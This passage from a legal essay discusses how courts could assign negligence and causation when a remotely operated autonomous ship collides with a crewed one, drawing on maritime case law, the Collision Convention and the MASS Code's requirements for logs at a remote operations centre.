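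The claimant must prove negligence and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not. The court does not always need direct evidence of the mistake. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a man passing a warehouse. The court held that a court can infer negligence when something under the defendant's control causes an accident that would not ordinarily happen with proper care.

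Baker applied a similar rule to the *Belpareil*. Dragging anchor is prima facie evidence of negligence, which means it is sufficient proof unless the owner shows that the cause involved no negligence or that reasonable skill and care could not have prevented the dragging. The *Belpareil*'s owner showed neither, and the *Kiran Australia* had held its position in the same anchorage until it had to take evasive action.

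In *The Merchant Prince* (1892), which is closer to a software failure, a steamship's steam steering gear failed and the ship hit a vessel at anchor. *The Merchant Prince (No 2)*, ICLR's index entry for the case, records that the Court of Appeal reversed the first judge's decision. The owners could rely on inevitable accident only if they identified the cause and showed that its result was unavoidable, or listed every possible cause and showed that the result of each was unavoidable. If nobody can explain why the software turned ship A, the ship's owner could find it very hard to do either.

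If ship A turned towards another ship in clear weather, a court could reasonably infer that something was wrong on ship A's side, but it would be much harder to infer that the operator was negligent. The operator did not write the software, set the alerts or draw up the roster, and a fault in any of these could explain the collision. Because the 1910 Collision Convention abolished legal presumptions of fault, it is safer to infer negligence from what this particular ship did, and then consider whose negligence could have caused it.

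Causation is easier for claimants in the United States, which did not join that convention. Under the rule in *The Pennsylvania* (1873), the owner of a ship that broke a statutory rule meant to prevent collisions has to prove that the breach could not have been a cause. Later American courts have softened the rule, but it remains important. If ship A had no proper look-out under Rule 5 of the COLREG, its owner would have to prove that a better look-out could not have prevented the collision. In England, the crewed ship's owner would have to prove that a better look-out probably would have prevented it. Courts in the two countries could therefore decide the version with an alert at two miles differently on the same evidence.

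### What the logs could show

Many of these questions could be answered from the logs that the MASS Code calls for. Paragraph 9.10 says they should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations. The ROC should use tamper-proof storage to keep the data it sends, receives and uses.

Good logs would show when the software changed ship A's route, where it estimated the crewed ship to be at the time, and whether anyone acknowledged the alert. In the version without an alert, the logs could show whether the software missed the crewed ship or detected it and judged the distance safe.

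Logs are often more reliable than people's accounts. On the day of the collision off Bangladesh, both masters recorded false accounts of it, although they should have known the voyage data recorders would contradict them. For the trial, the *Kiran Australia*'s master made a statement after watching a computer reconstruction of the collision. Baker found the statement "largely useless" because it mostly described what the master could see in the reconstruction. A remote operator should therefore write down what they remember before anyone shows them a replay.

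A complete log can show that ship A's window was open, but not that the operator was looking at it, unless a camera or eye tracker recorded this. It also cannot show directly what a second operator would have done. If data is missing without a good explanation, an English court can draw an adverse inference against the party that should have kept it.

Sound may be the most important omission. On the *Belpareil*, the recorder picked up the crew saying at 00:05 that they could not control the ship, 16 minutes before they broadcast a general warning. When a ship has no crew, such conversations take place ashore. The MASS Code mentions the treaty requirements for voyage data recorders in its provisions on storage at an ROC, but it does not expressly call for recording speech in the room. If an operator told a supervisor across the desk that six ships were too many, and the supervisor told them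 to carry on, the only evidence might be the word of two people who each have reason to blame the other.
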